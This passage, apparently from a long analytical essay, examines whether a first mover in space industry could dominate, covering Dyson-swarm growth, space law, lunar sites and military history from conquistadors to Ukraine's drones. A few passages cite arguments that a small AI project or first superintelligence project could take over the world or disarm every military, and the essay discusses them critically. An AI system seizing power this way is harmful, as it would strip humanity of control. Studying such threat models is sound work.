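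The table assumes that both sides grow at the same rate, that neither shares what it has, and that neither interferes with the other. Equal growth is doubtful over such a long period. Suppose B starts five years late, but with better machines that quadruple every year instead of tripling. B overtakes A about 24 years after A began. An industry the size of a small power station needs about 40 years of tripling to use all the Sun's output, so B overtakes A well before the output is all in use and ends with about 97 per cent of it. B could well have better machines, since it would have had five more years of research and could learn from A's mistakes.

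Most of the sunlight would also stay unclaimed until very late. Five years before the unclaimed sunlight ran out, A would be using less than half of one per cent of the total. A rival that noticed by then could still seek a share through negotiation or force.

Even a follower that lost badly would be rich. In the five-year case, B's 0.4 per cent is about nine million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A would have 243 times as much as B, but it is far from obvious that A could coerce B.

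### Jordan Stone's race for the Sun

Jordan Stone, who writes about the governance of space, argues that a single country or company might gain control of the Sun's energy in roughly this way. He divides the contest for humanity's long-term future into three stages. First, someone might use AI or machines that copy themselves to take control of the Earth. If nobody did, someone might take control of the solar system by building a Dyson swarm. If that didn't happen either, the contest would move to the galaxy.

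Stone guesses that the first stage will decide about 70 per cent of the outcome and the second about 30 per cent. The third, the galaxy, hardly counts because anyone with a swarm could send out starships sooner than a rival without one, and could stop the rival's ships. He thinks construction of a swarm could start between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when very capable AI arrives.

Stone expects a first-mover advantage mainly because catching up would be expensive. In his model, which builds on Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, the first mover's collectors cover 80 times their original area after four years of multiplying. A rival that started then would need 80 times the original investment to match them. If the first project cost $500 million, a figure Stone says he picked at random, the latecomer would have to spend $40 billion.

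That starting price is too low. Metzger's fuller estimate for starting lunar industry, a much smaller job, was $17 billion to $60 billion, and 80 times that is $1.4 trillion to $4.8 trillion. Hardly any country could raise that much quickly. But a latecomer would buy many copies of a proven machine, which cost far less per tonne than the first one.

Stone also suggests that a first mover might hide what it was doing by posing as an ordinary asteroid miner. He gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and even then not for long. A reader of his essay was more doubtful, pointing out that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist and that closing the gap quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could run in secret.

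Another of Stone's reasons seems to favour latecomers at least as much as the leader. Collectors close to the Sun shade those further out, so he expects rivals to race inwards until their equipment is about to melt, and doubts that several owners could coexist. But a sphere at a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun has only a hundredth of the area of one at the Earth's distance, so a latecomer that could build there would need a hundredth as many collectors to take the light from everyone further out. The collectors would reach about 1,000 kelvin, too hot for ordinary solar cells, so this would take new technology. Still, a swarm further out would be secure only if its owner could stop others from building closer to the Sun.

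Stone's energy figures also need correcting. He writes that a thousandth of a full swarm would produce 700 million times as much energy as the Earth. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a thousandth of that is about 3.8 × 10²³ watts.

| A thousandth of the Sun's output compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth (1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts) | 2.2 million |
| Energy people use today (about 2 × 10¹³ watts) | 19 billion |

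His figure of 700 million matches neither comparison. It still wouldn't match if the collectors turned a third of the light into useful power, which would divide both ratios by three. The mistake makes little difference to his argument, because any of these multiples would be enough to far outstrip every economy on Earth.

He is less sure about timing. In his essay, he estimates that building a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years, but when a reader asked where the range came from, he agreed that he had not justified it. He based it mostly on his own unpublished version of Armstrong and Sandberg's model, and he asked readers to treat it as a subjective opinion.

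Davidson replied to Stone that the contest might be over before anyone built a swarm. The sunlight reaching the Earth is nearly 9,000 times the energy people use, so an economy on Earth could double about 13 times before it ran short of energy. Davidson guessed, though he said he might be wrong, that this was enough room for one country to gain a decisive strategic advantage through superexponential growth before it left the planet. Stone answered that a weaker country might put its effort into space while the leader was building on Earth, and overtake it later.

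Another reader doubted that any rival would let the leader have a head start. The reader argued that a country able to build a swarm could also build self-copying factories at home, so every country with that technology would already be expanding as fast as it could. The reader compared waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow for a century. This is a strong argument against the idea that one country might get ahead because the others weren't paying attention. It doesn't apply to a rival that wants to start but hasn't yet worked out how.

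### Whether debris could trap everyone else on Earth

A first mover would have a much larger advantage if it could stop others from leaving Earth. In *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Fin Moorhouse concludes that orbital debris probably couldn't have that effect over the next two decades or so.

If growing traffic led to a runaway chain of accidental collisions around the Earth, satellites would suffer badly, but rockets bound for deep space could still get through. The main reason is that such a rocket spends only about eight minutes in the crowded region, whereas a satellite stays there for years. Moorhouse estimates that debris would currently destroy about one such rocket in two million. Under pessimistic assumptions, a runaway chain of collisions would raise the cost of each successful launch by about 28 per cent.

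Moorhouse thinks such a chain of collisions is more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion, if operators keep breaking disposal rules and nobody gets much better at avoiding or clearing up debris.

He is somewhat more concerned about deliberately created debris, but he expects shielding to make launches very hard to prevent. He also thinks other countries could see preparations on that scale, so a ban would be fairly easy to monitor. He says access to space has no "Gibraltar-style" chokepoint. Dolman compared low orbit to such a strait, though he was thinking of weapons, not debris.

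Moorhouse acknowledges that there may be better ways to block launches. But any country that used them would be attacking other countries' spacecraft, and would be giving up the peaceful route to dominance that makes Davidson's argument unusual.

### What the law allows

The basic law of space is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which the United States and 108 other countries had joined by 2020. Article II forbids countries from appropriating space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by "any other means". Article I gives every country free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

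Several other articles matter to a country that wants to build an industry:

- Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to supervise it.
- Article VIII lets owners keep whatever they land or construct on a celestial body.
- Article IX obliges countries to show "due regard" for one another's interests, and to consult before doing anything that they think might cause harmful interference.
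- Article XII opens every station on the Moon to visitors from other member countries, on a basis of reciprocity and with reasonable notice.

The treaty doesn't mention mining. A law the US Congress passed in 2015, now part of the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, allows American citizens to own, use and sell material they commercially recover from an asteroid or elsewhere in space, subject to the country's international obligations. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. EJIL Blog's *What on Earth is Happening to Space Law?* describes that law as benefiting high-tech companies that invest in space resources. The United Arab Emirates and Japan have since done the same. Japan's law, passed in 2021, gives companies ownership of what they extract under a government-approved plan.

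Whether these laws comply with the treaty is disputed. The European Society of International Law's *Space Mining in Practice* calls the legality of space mining highly controversial among both states and experts. According to an article in The Space Review, the argument against its legality is that governments must make their companies obey the treaty, so a company may not appropriate what a national space agency may not.

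Supporters of space mining usually compare it with fishing on the high seas, which no country owns but where a trawler's crew owns its catch. Practice so far supports them, since the United States, Russia, Japan and China have all kept the samples they brought back, with little protest. In 2020 NASA arranged to buy small amounts of lunar soil from companies, in one case for a dollar, partly to set a precedent for such sales.

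The comparison with fishing works for a few kilograms of dust, but much less well for the projects in the long-term version of the claim. A miner that processes a whole asteroid leaves nothing for anyone else, whereas a trawler leaves the sea. The thin film for a Dyson swarm would use up about a seventh of the asteroid belt's mass. If companies own everything they extract and may extract as much as they like, the ban on appropriation protects only what nobody has extracted yet.

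Article VIII leads to the same result for land. A country could not own the ground under a lunar industry, but it would own the machines, including those built by other machines, and nobody else could use the ground while the machines stood there. Other governments could object that this is appropriation by occupation, and they would have a good case under the wording of Article II, but the treaty sets up no court to hear it.

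A later treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979, declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and calls for an international regime to govern mining. By 2020, only 17 of the 95 members of the UN's space committee had ratified it. A U.S. executive order that year rejected the agreement and declared that the United States does not view space as a global commons.

### Safety zones and the UN's draft principles

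The United States has had more success persuading other countries to adopt its reading. NASA's *Artemis Accords* (2020) set out principles for exploring the Moon and affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. They are a "political understanding," not a treaty. Uzbekistan became the 77th country to sign in October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). China and Russia, which are planning a lunar base of their own, have not signed.

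The Accords' provisions on safety zones are the most relevant to keeping others out. Starlust's *Can NASA restrict China's access around its Moon Base?* quotes the definition, which covers any area where normal work or an accident "could reasonably cause harmful interference". The zones are supposed to be temporary and change as the work does. NASA presents them as a way to give notice and coordinate, so a zone would not legally bar anyone from entering.

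How far the zones can keep others out depends largely on their size, which the signatories haven't agreed on. Al Falasi, one of the officials interviewed for *Artemis Accords nations grapple with how to handle emergencies and 'harmful interference'*, said they "could be small, could be big". The same article reports that NASA had not approached China or Russia about joining, because of restrictions on its dealings with them. The countries most likely to dispute a zone are therefore outside the group working out the rules.

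China and Russia take part in talks at the United Nations, where a working group has been drafting principles on space resources. The Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities' *Updated Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* (2025) separated points on which members seemed broadly to agree from possible additions. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that the statement that extraction does not inherently constitute appropriation was still unsettled. That wording closely follows the Artemis Accords. The UN committee works by consensus, so if it adopted the statement, China and Russia would have accepted the American reading.

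In April 2026 the group's chair, Steven Freeland, reported that it was going through the draft step by step and hoped to reach consensus by 2027, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. In September the group published a consolidated draft that selected, combined or dropped earlier alternatives. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, thinks the principles may become the foundations of international law on space resources. The group planned six meetings before the subcommittee's next session in April 2027.

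Even if it succeeds, the principles won't be binding. At the April session, one delegation that spoke of returning to the Moon to stay told the United Nations subcommittee that no further binding agreements were needed. A country in the lead has an obvious reason to prefer principles that don't bind it.

### The few good places on the Moon

The first arrival has its best chance of excluding others where good sites are scarce. An industry that kept tripling in size would need decades to fill the solar system, so a rival that arrived five years late would still find almost all of it empty. But that rival might find every good site at the Moon's south pole already taken.

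Ünüvar (2025), in *Does International Space Law Permit the Prioritisation of Scientific Resource Activities*, describes growing competition between scientists and companies for sites on the Moon, because both are interested in its ice and suitable sites are limited. The sunniest peaks are scarcer still, with a total area of about one square kilometre according to *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (2016), by Martin Elvis, Tony Milligan and Alanna Krolikowski. Elvis and his colleagues imagined a country placing a solar telescope on one of the peaks and asking others to stay away so as not to disturb it. The country would in effect own the peak without having claimed any territory.

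Safety zones could also keep others out, on a larger scale. Rocket exhaust throws lunar dust a long way, so in 2011 NASA asked future visitors to land at least two kilometres from the Apollo sites. A zone of that radius covers more than 12 square kilometres, enough to include a peak and the ground around it. The United States and China have both considered landing sites near Shackleton, a crater close to the Moon's south pole, so a dispute over access could arise long before anyone builds a factory.

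A latecomer shut out of the peaks would be at a disadvantage. In the model by Metzger and colleagues, moving from a polar peak to a site nearer the equator leaves the final industry less than a tenth as large. If industry triples every year, a tenfold gap equals a delay of about two years, which gives the leader a share of about 90 per cent in the table above. A nuclear reactor would remove much of the disadvantage, since it works anywhere. The ice would be harder to replace, but nobody knows yet whether it is scarce.

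Geostationary orbit is a precedent for sharing scarce places in space. Satellites in this ring, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, stay over one point on the ground, and they need to keep some distance apart so that their signals don't interfere. For years countries got positions first come, first served. In 1976 several equatorial countries claimed the stretches of orbit above them, and the space powers ignored the claims. But in the 1980s the members of the International Telecommunication Union agreed to reserve positions for every country, including those with no satellites.

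Arriving first was an advantage because the early users kept the positions they already had. Latecomers still got something, partly because the space powers needed everyone's cooperation to keep their radio signals free of interference. A lunar industry that made its own parts and sold nothing to Earth would need much less from other countries.

### Whether law would bind a dominant power

Any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty under Article XVI by giving one year's notice. An industry that tripled annually would be three times as large by the time the withdrawal took effect. The leading country might not need to withdraw, since the treaty is vague enough that the country could interpret the rules in its own favour.

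Powerful countries have withdrawn from treaties and rejected international rulings. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice, to build defences that the treaty banned. China rejected a 2016 ruling by an international tribunal against its claims in the South China Sea and kept the artificial islands it had built there. The closest parallel to space mining is deep-seabed mining, which a UN authority regulates under a treaty that the United States never joined. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law.

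But claims on paper haven't been enough to keep others out either. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the lands outside Europe between them. England, France and the Netherlands ignored the agreement and settled wherever the Spanish and Portuguese weren't strong enough to stop them. Spain held on to its silver mines because it had towns, officials and soldiers around them, but it lost Jamaica and never occupied most of North America. A country that claimed the whole asteroid belt would have to guard more than a million asteroids.

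Law probably has the most influence before any country is far ahead. Mining companies want to show investors that their ownership is secure, and a government that expects rivals to respect its safety zones has a reason to respect theirs. MacAskill's suggested limits on claims would be easiest to agree on at that stage, when no country can be sure that it will lead. Once a country is clearly ahead, it has much less to gain from such limits, and the others can offer it little in return.

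## When a technical lead wins wars

A country could own most of the asteroid belt and still be unable to make anyone on Earth obey it. To force obedience, it would have to use its factories to build armed forces that could beat other countries' forces, and then get what it wanted from the victory.

### How output becomes military power

A larger economy can pay for more weapons, for better ones, and for replacements when the enemy destroys them. In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote a simple model of what numbers are worth when both sides aim their fire. Each side loses units in proportion to the number of enemy units shooting at it:

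A's losses per hour = b × (number of B's units)

B's losses per hour = a × (number of A's units)

Here *a* and *b* measure how deadly one unit of each side is. If the two sides fight to the finish, A wins when a × A² is larger than b × B². The number of units is squared because extra units add to a side's own fire and also spread the enemy's fire over more targets.

| Size of the larger force | Share it loses if weapons are equally good | How much deadlier the smaller side's units must be to draw |
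|---|---|---|
| 2 times the smaller | 13% | 4 times |
| 5 times | 2% | 25 times |
| 10 times | 0.5% | 100 times |

Real battles fit these equations poorly, because soldiers hide, surrender and run away. The equations hardly apply to guerrillas, since nobody can aim at people they can't find. But the equations explain why a robot army ten times the size of its rival's would be so alarming if the two met in the open.

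The ability to replace losses matters most in long wars. Japan lost four of its six large aircraft carriers at Midway in June 1942. By the end of the war the United States had commissioned 17 new carriers of a single class, and in 1944 it built about 96,000 aircraft to Japan's 28,000. Chris Brose, an executive at the arms company Anduril, told the Hoover Institution that the United States has since lost much of this ability. After the Cold War, its planners expected to win quickly and fire few weapons, so it came to rely on one supplier for each weapon.

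Total output is still a rough guide to military strength. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* describes GDP as the most common measure of national power, but not necessarily a good one. On Maddison's figures, China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820 and Britain about 5 per cent. Yet Britain won the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, partly because it had iron steamships that could tow warships up Chinese rivers. Most of China's output went on feeding its people, so its government had little left for a navy.

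### Where the 30-year lead comes from

On their Forethought podcast about the industrial explosion, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why a country with twice its rival's GDP could be 30 years ahead in technology, and why that could be enough for military dominance. The 30-year figure probably comes from Davidson's Forethought essay, which gives roughly that as the time national economies have recently taken to double. At that pace, the rival would take 30 years to reach the leading country's current output.

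These are years of progress at the old speed. If economic output doubled every year, a country could gain "30 years" on its rival in a single year.

The conversion from output to technology is doubtful, though. By the same rule, the United States, whose economy is eight times the size of Britain's, would be three doublings, or 90 years, ahead, and Britain would have the technology of the 1930s. Britain's economy is smaller mainly because it has fewer people, and it shares most American inventions. A leader that wanted dominance could stop sharing its inventions, but the size of its lead would still depend on why its output had doubled. If it had only built twice as many of the same robots, it would have no technical lead. If all the growth came from higher productivity, at the 1 per cent a year that Nordhaus found for the United States in the early 2000s, a doubling would represent about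 70 years of progress.

The Cold War is a fairly direct test of the claim. On Maddison's figures, Soviet output never reached half the American level, so the United States had the required two-to-one lead for over forty years. It was well ahead in electronics by the 1980s, but it didn't have a 30-year lead across all fields, and the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit. Soviet leaders kept up by spending perhaps 15 per cent of output on their armed forces, at least about twice the American share. Nuclear weapons help explain why the United States couldn't dictate terms despite being richer, but they don't explain why its technical lead was so small.

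A country might get a 30-year lead more directly by putting millions of AI researchers to work on weapons. That would speed up design more than testing and production. The US government chose the maker of its F-35 fighter in 2001 and approved full-rate production in 2024. A government in a hurry could cut much of the bureaucracy from those 23 years, but it would still have to build prototypes, fly them and find out why they failed.

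### The Gulf War

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could quickly do decades of military research and give its owners "complete dominance over those who don't" have it. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with guided bombs, stealth aircraft and better tank sights destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

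The historian Carter Malkasian (2021) gives a slightly lower figure of 240 coalition soldiers killed, or about one in 3,700, compared with two to five in every hundred in most earlier wars. The air campaign had destroyed a fifth of Iraq's troops, tanks and armoured carriers before the ground attack. The number of Iraqi dead is uncertain, but the Project on Defense Alternatives, a small American think tank, estimated 20,000 to 26,000 military deaths, in the lower part of Aschenbrenner's range.

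Aschenbrenner's estimate of the technical gap is reasonable as an average. Most of Iraq's tanks were 1950s and 1960s designs, though its best, the Soviet T-72, entered service only about twelve years before the American M1A1.

In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle accepted that the technology mattered but argued that it could not explain the result by itself. The US Marines attacked in M60A1 tanks, a 1960s model without the Army's heat-sensing sights, and their losses were also very low. Biddle thought the new weapons worked so well because Iraqi soldiers made mistakes that left them vulnerable.

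His main example is the Battle of 73 Easting on 26 February 1991, when nine American tanks and about a dozen other armoured vehicles met a unit of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The Americans destroyed 28 Iraqi tanks in 23 minutes without losing a soldier. The Iraqis had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles couldn't stop a shell, and they gave away the tanks' positions. The Iraqis had also failed to post lookouts far enough forward, so many crews were still sheltering outside their tanks when the Americans arrived.

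Biddle reran the battle under different conditions in a detailed computer reconstruction. American losses rose sharply when he removed the Americans' advanced sights and air support, and also when he kept the American forces unchanged but corrected the Iraqi mistakes. He concluded that technology had multiplied the effect of a difference in skill.

A later battle supports him. In March 2002 the United States searched a small Afghan valley with nearly every kind of sensor it had before attacking the al-Qaeda fighters there. By Biddle's account, the search detected fewer than half of the positions that soldiers eventually found. The fighters were poor and badly armed, but they knew how to hide.

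Biddle's account fits the details better, particularly the Marines' experience. It doesn't show that skill could make up for every technical gap, and his simulation tested only the technology of 1991. Sensors that could see through a hillside would remove the main thing that saved the fighters in that valley. But an AI adviser good enough to tell an inexperienced officer to dig in and post lookouts would prevent the Iraqi errors, and a country wouldn't need the world's best model for that.

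### Mexico and Peru

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2020 essay that Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took over huge regions with tiny forces, using technology and cunning only somewhat better than their opponents'. He concluded that a small AI project might be able to take over the world without being overwhelmingly more advanced than everyone else.

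Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. In 1532, Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in front of his army, killing thousands of his attendants without losing any of their own men.

But in June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then reached the city and killed many of its people, including the new emperor. When Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards, 13 small warships built for the lake around the city, and tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated Aztec rule. His men had the same steel swords, horses and guns in both years, so the ships were the only technological change.

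Pizarro also arrived at a good moment. An epidemic, probably of European origin, seems to have killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir, and Atahualpa had just beaten his half-brother in a civil war over the throne. When the Incas rebelled in 1536, they learned to trap Spanish columns in mountain passes and roll boulders onto them. The Spaniards held Cusco with the help of local allies, but the last Inca stronghold survived until 1572. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), considers disease and native allies more important than Spanish weapons, and steel swords more useful than guns or horses.

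After readers objected that he had played down disease, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. The example of Albuquerque still supported his conclusion, because Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz with a few thousand men and without smallpox weakening the defenders.

*Empires of the Weak* (2019), by J. C. Sharman, a professor of international relations at Cambridge, argues that Europeans had no general military advantage over Asian and African states before the late eighteenth century. The Portuguese could take ports because the rulers of the great land empires cared much more about land and the taxes it yielded than about the sea. Europeans who did challenge those rulers usually fared badly. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, and four years later it begged the emperor's pardon and paid him a fine.

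These cases suggest that a modest technical lead is most dangerous when the victim is already divided. Cortés depended more on his Tlaxcalan allies than on his cannon. A country somewhat ahead in AI might likewise do better by arming one side in a rival's civil war than by invading. The cases are weak precedents for a leading country acting alone against organised states.

### Colonial wars and lost wars

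By the late nineteenth century, Europeans had the general advantage that Sharman thinks they lacked earlier. Steamboats carried them up rivers, quinine protected them from malaria, and machine guns let small units stop large ones. The table compares a few of their battles with more recent wars.

| Battle or war | Deaths on the better-armed side | Deaths on the other side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
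| Isandlwana, 1879 | 1,300 British and African troops | At least 1,000 Zulus | Zulu victory |
| Adwa, 1896 | About 6,000 Italian and Eritrean troops | About 4,000 Ethiopians or more | Ethiopia stayed independent |
| Omdurman, 1898 | 48 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops | About 11,000 Sudanese | Britain took control of Sudan |
| Vietnam, 1965–75 | 58,000 Americans and some 250,000 South Vietnamese soldiers | About 1.1 million fighters | North Vietnam took the South |
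| Gulf War, 1991 | 240 coalition soldiers | 20,000 to 26,000 Iraqis | Iraq left Kuwait |
| Afghanistan, 2001–21 | 2,400 Americans and at least 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police | More than 50,000 | The Taliban returned to power |

Omdurman is the kind of victory people expect from a decisive technical lead. A Sudanese army of about 50,000 charged across open ground at half as many men with machine guns and modern rifles. At Isandlwana the British also had better rifles, but their officers spread the line too thinly and left the camp undefended, and some 20,000 Zulus with spears overran it. At Adwa the Italians lost to an army that had bought tens of thousands of European rifles, some of them from Italy.

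The United States rarely lost a large battle in Vietnam or Afghanistan. Its economy was about a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's. That is ten doublings, or three centuries of technology under the 30-year rule. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that the United States spent $2.3 trillion on the Afghan war, more than a hundred years of Afghan output. In 2001, the Americans supplied the bombs while Afghan allies did much of the fighting on the ground, and the Taliban fell within about two months. It was much harder to govern the country against opponents who were willing to wait 20 years.

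Ivan Arreguín-Toft, a political scientist, counted wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side had at least five times the other's power, measured by population and armed forces. The stronger side won 88 per cent of those that began before 1850 but only 45 per cent of those that began after 1950. He attributes the change to strategy, as weaker sides increasingly avoided open battle and fought as guerrillas, which large conventional armies handled badly. Many weaker sides also had foreign suppliers. The Soviet Union and China, for example, supplied North Vietnam.

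A government that lost only robots might face less pressure at home to give up, and cameras linked to AI could make it much harder for guerrillas to hide among civilians. The leading country's aims also matter. Keeping a hostile population obedient takes years, but a country that only wanted to stop a rival from building chip factories could bomb the factories from time to time without occupying any territory.

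*Thoughts on AGI and world government* takes the argument furthest, suggesting that the first project to develop superintelligence might rapidly build its own army and disarm every other military power without bloodshed, unless others stopped it quickly. Past wars can't show whether this could happen, because their armies were all made up of people. But they give reason to ask how the disarming would work, since a losing enemy usually scatters, hides its weapons and waits.

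### Armies that adopt new weapons badly

A country can also invent a weapon and fail to use it well. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers during the First World War. Its admirals treated them mainly as scouts and support for battleships, and for most of the interwar period the air force controlled their planes. The American and Japanese navies made the carrier their main means of attack, and by 1941 they had the best carrier forces in the world.

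Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, uses aircraft carriers as a main case in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that who benefits from a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far an organisation has to change to use it. Rich countries can usually find the money. Change is harder for armed forces that are old, seldom experiment, and define their job narrowly, because a new method threatens the careers of people who mastered the old one. A cheap but disruptive innovation can therefore help newcomers more than established powers.

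Jeffrey Ding made a similar point about whole economies in his history of dyes and machine tools, and he and Allan Dafoe applied it to war in *Engines of power* (2023). They argue that a general-purpose technology such as electricity or AI changes military strength slowly, because it has to spread through many separate inventions and much of the benefit comes through civilian industry. The countries whose forces can draw on a strong industrial base in that technology gain most, which is encouraging for China.

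American officers give themselves similar warnings. *Modern War Journal* (2026), from West Point's Modern War Institute, warns that "technology absent doctrine creates vulnerability". A Hoover Institution study argues that to deter a great power, the United States has to show that it can both lead in particular weapons and keep adapting its forces and arms industry through a long war.

AI could make organisations easier to change. Robots have no careers to protect, and their owner can give a million of them new tactics overnight. But for some time people would still decide what to buy and whom to trust with it. A government afraid of a coup might also have good reasons to be slow to give software control of its army.

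### Cheap weapons and the weaker side

The Gulf War taught American planners to rely on a small number of excellent weapons. T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, argued that this was becoming a mistake. Hammes (2020), in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*, predicted an era of "mass precision", in which almost anyone could afford accurate weapons in large numbers. He gave prices:

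- A jet-powered attack drone with over twice the range of an F-35 fighter cost $2 million, a forty-fifth as much as the fighter.
- A container ship carrying 40 to 50 missiles would cost about $125 million, a fraction of the price of a small US warship.
- University of Virginia students had made an $800 drone with a 3D printer and a mobile phone, and it could fly about 30 miles by itself.

Small drones carry small warheads, but Hammes pointed out that they can set off explosive material already at the target, such as the fuel in a parked aircraft. He expected defenders to gain most, because they can hide until they fire, while an army that moves reveals its position. Cheap weapons could therefore create a deep zone that neither side can cross.

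Some of his numbers were too optimistic. He suggested that a factory with 1,000 fast printers could make 100,000 drone bodies a day, which would require each printer to finish one every 14 minutes. The bodies are also easier to make than the rest of the drone. Ukraine made about 6,000 drones a day in 2024, largely from Chinese components.

The war in Ukraine has otherwise supported his view fairly well. Ukraine had almost no navy, but it used missiles and explosive drone boats to sink 13 Russian ships in about two years. In June 2025 it smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and attacked bombers on their airfields. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

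They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones never reached their targets. Even at an 80 per cent failure rate, an attacker using $500 drones would spend only $12,500 to destroy a tank worth several million dollars, assuming the tank takes five hits.

Biddle argued in 2023 that tank losses in Ukraine were ordinary by the standards of the world wars. Britain sent more than 400 tanks into the Battle of Amiens in August 1918, and only six were fit to fight on the fifth day. Drones have become much more numerous since Biddle wrote, but the front line has still moved slowly, as it did in 1916.

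Technical leads in this war have also been short-lived. A speaker at the Hoover Institution said that Russian jamming of satellite navigation had made American guided bombs and rockets much less effective. Daniel Patt, a former official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Congress in 2024 that one type of guided shell hit its target 70 per cent of the time when it first reached Ukraine and 6 per cent six weeks later. Iraq had no chance to adapt in this way in 1991.

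AI has helped with two fairly specific jobs so far. One is guiding a drone over the last stretch when jamming cuts off its pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that this raised the success rate from 10 or 20 per cent to 70 or 80. The other is sorting through information to find targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found that a US Army unit using AI software could handle targeting with about 20 people, compared with about 2,000 at a headquarters in the 2003 Iraq war. But faster targeting can let mistakes through. Israeli officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that one system had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants and was wrong about one time in ten. They said they often spent around 20 seconds checking a name.

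In most of these cases, people still chose the targets. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that competition may push armies towards a "battlefield singularity", where machines fight faster than people can follow. Nobody has fought such a war yet, but an army that reached that point first could have a very large advantage over one that still waited for human decisions.

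Cheap weapons can also hurt the strongest military power directly. By June 2026, Iranian missile attacks on American bases in the Gulf had hit five tanker aircraft and destroyed an early-warning plane worth about $300 million, leaving the United States with 15 of that type.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether AGI would mainly spread destructive power to more people. Hammes's evidence suggests it would for the next few years. But cheap weapons favour the weaker side only while the stronger side has few of them. A country whose robot factories doubled every year would soon have the most drones as well as the best ones, and Lanchester's arithmetic would then favour it. Cheap drones protect a follower much better against a leader with twice its output than against one with a hundred times its output.

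### Control of space

Armies on the ground already use satellites to carry messages, watch for missile launches, photograph enemy positions and give soldiers and weapons their own positions. In 1991, satellite navigation let the coalition cross a part of the Iraqi desert with hardly any landmarks. Ukrainian units have relied on SpaceX's Starlink for communications since the Russian invasion of 2022.

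Such dependence makes satellites a good target. Garretson (2026) warns in *Resilience from Above* that one nuclear explosion in low orbit could wreck nearly every satellite there within weeks. Colliding wreckage might make some orbits hazardous for centuries, and for more than a year radiation could disable replacement satellites. An American nuclear test in 1962 damaged about a third of the roughly two dozen satellites then in low orbit.

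Garretson, the former Air University officer who wants the United States to become a spacepower, thinks lunar industry could supply the replacements. Machines on the Moon or near an asteroid would make solar panels and large antennas and send them to orbits above the radiation. He calculates that reaching those orbits from the Moon takes between a seventh and a quarter of the propellant needed from Earth. An electromagnetic launcher on the Moon, delivered by four SpaceX Starship rockets, could throw a ton of material every two hours, or 4,380 tons a year. Destroying American satellites and launch sites would then not force the United States out of space, so an enemy might not try.

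This is a more modest and more believable use of lunar industry than ruling the world. Chips would be less of an obstacle than they are to an industry that keeps tripling, because a stockpile for a few hundred satellites would weigh very little. Garretson thinks the United States could be in a position to do this within a decade, but nobody has yet made a working solar panel from lunar soil on the Moon. It would also be expensive. The two low-orbit military constellations he mentions cost about $12.6 billion, so the $88 billion that an earlier study gave for a small lunar outpost would buy seven spare sets. Launching the spares would still require surviving launch sites and waiting for the radiation to fade.

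A lunar launcher would make a poor weapon against targets on the ground. A ton of rock reaching the Earth at 11 kilometres a second carries as much energy as about 14 tons of TNT, and it would lose some of that in the atmosphere. A year's output of Garretson's launcher would carry about as much energy as four Hiroshima bombs, and each rock would be visible throughout a journey of several days.

Weapons in low orbit are a more serious possibility. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying regularly, and whether the country could use interceptors in orbit to shut rivals out of space. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the satellites, blinding them with ground-based lasers, or attacking launch sites. Parrack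 expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

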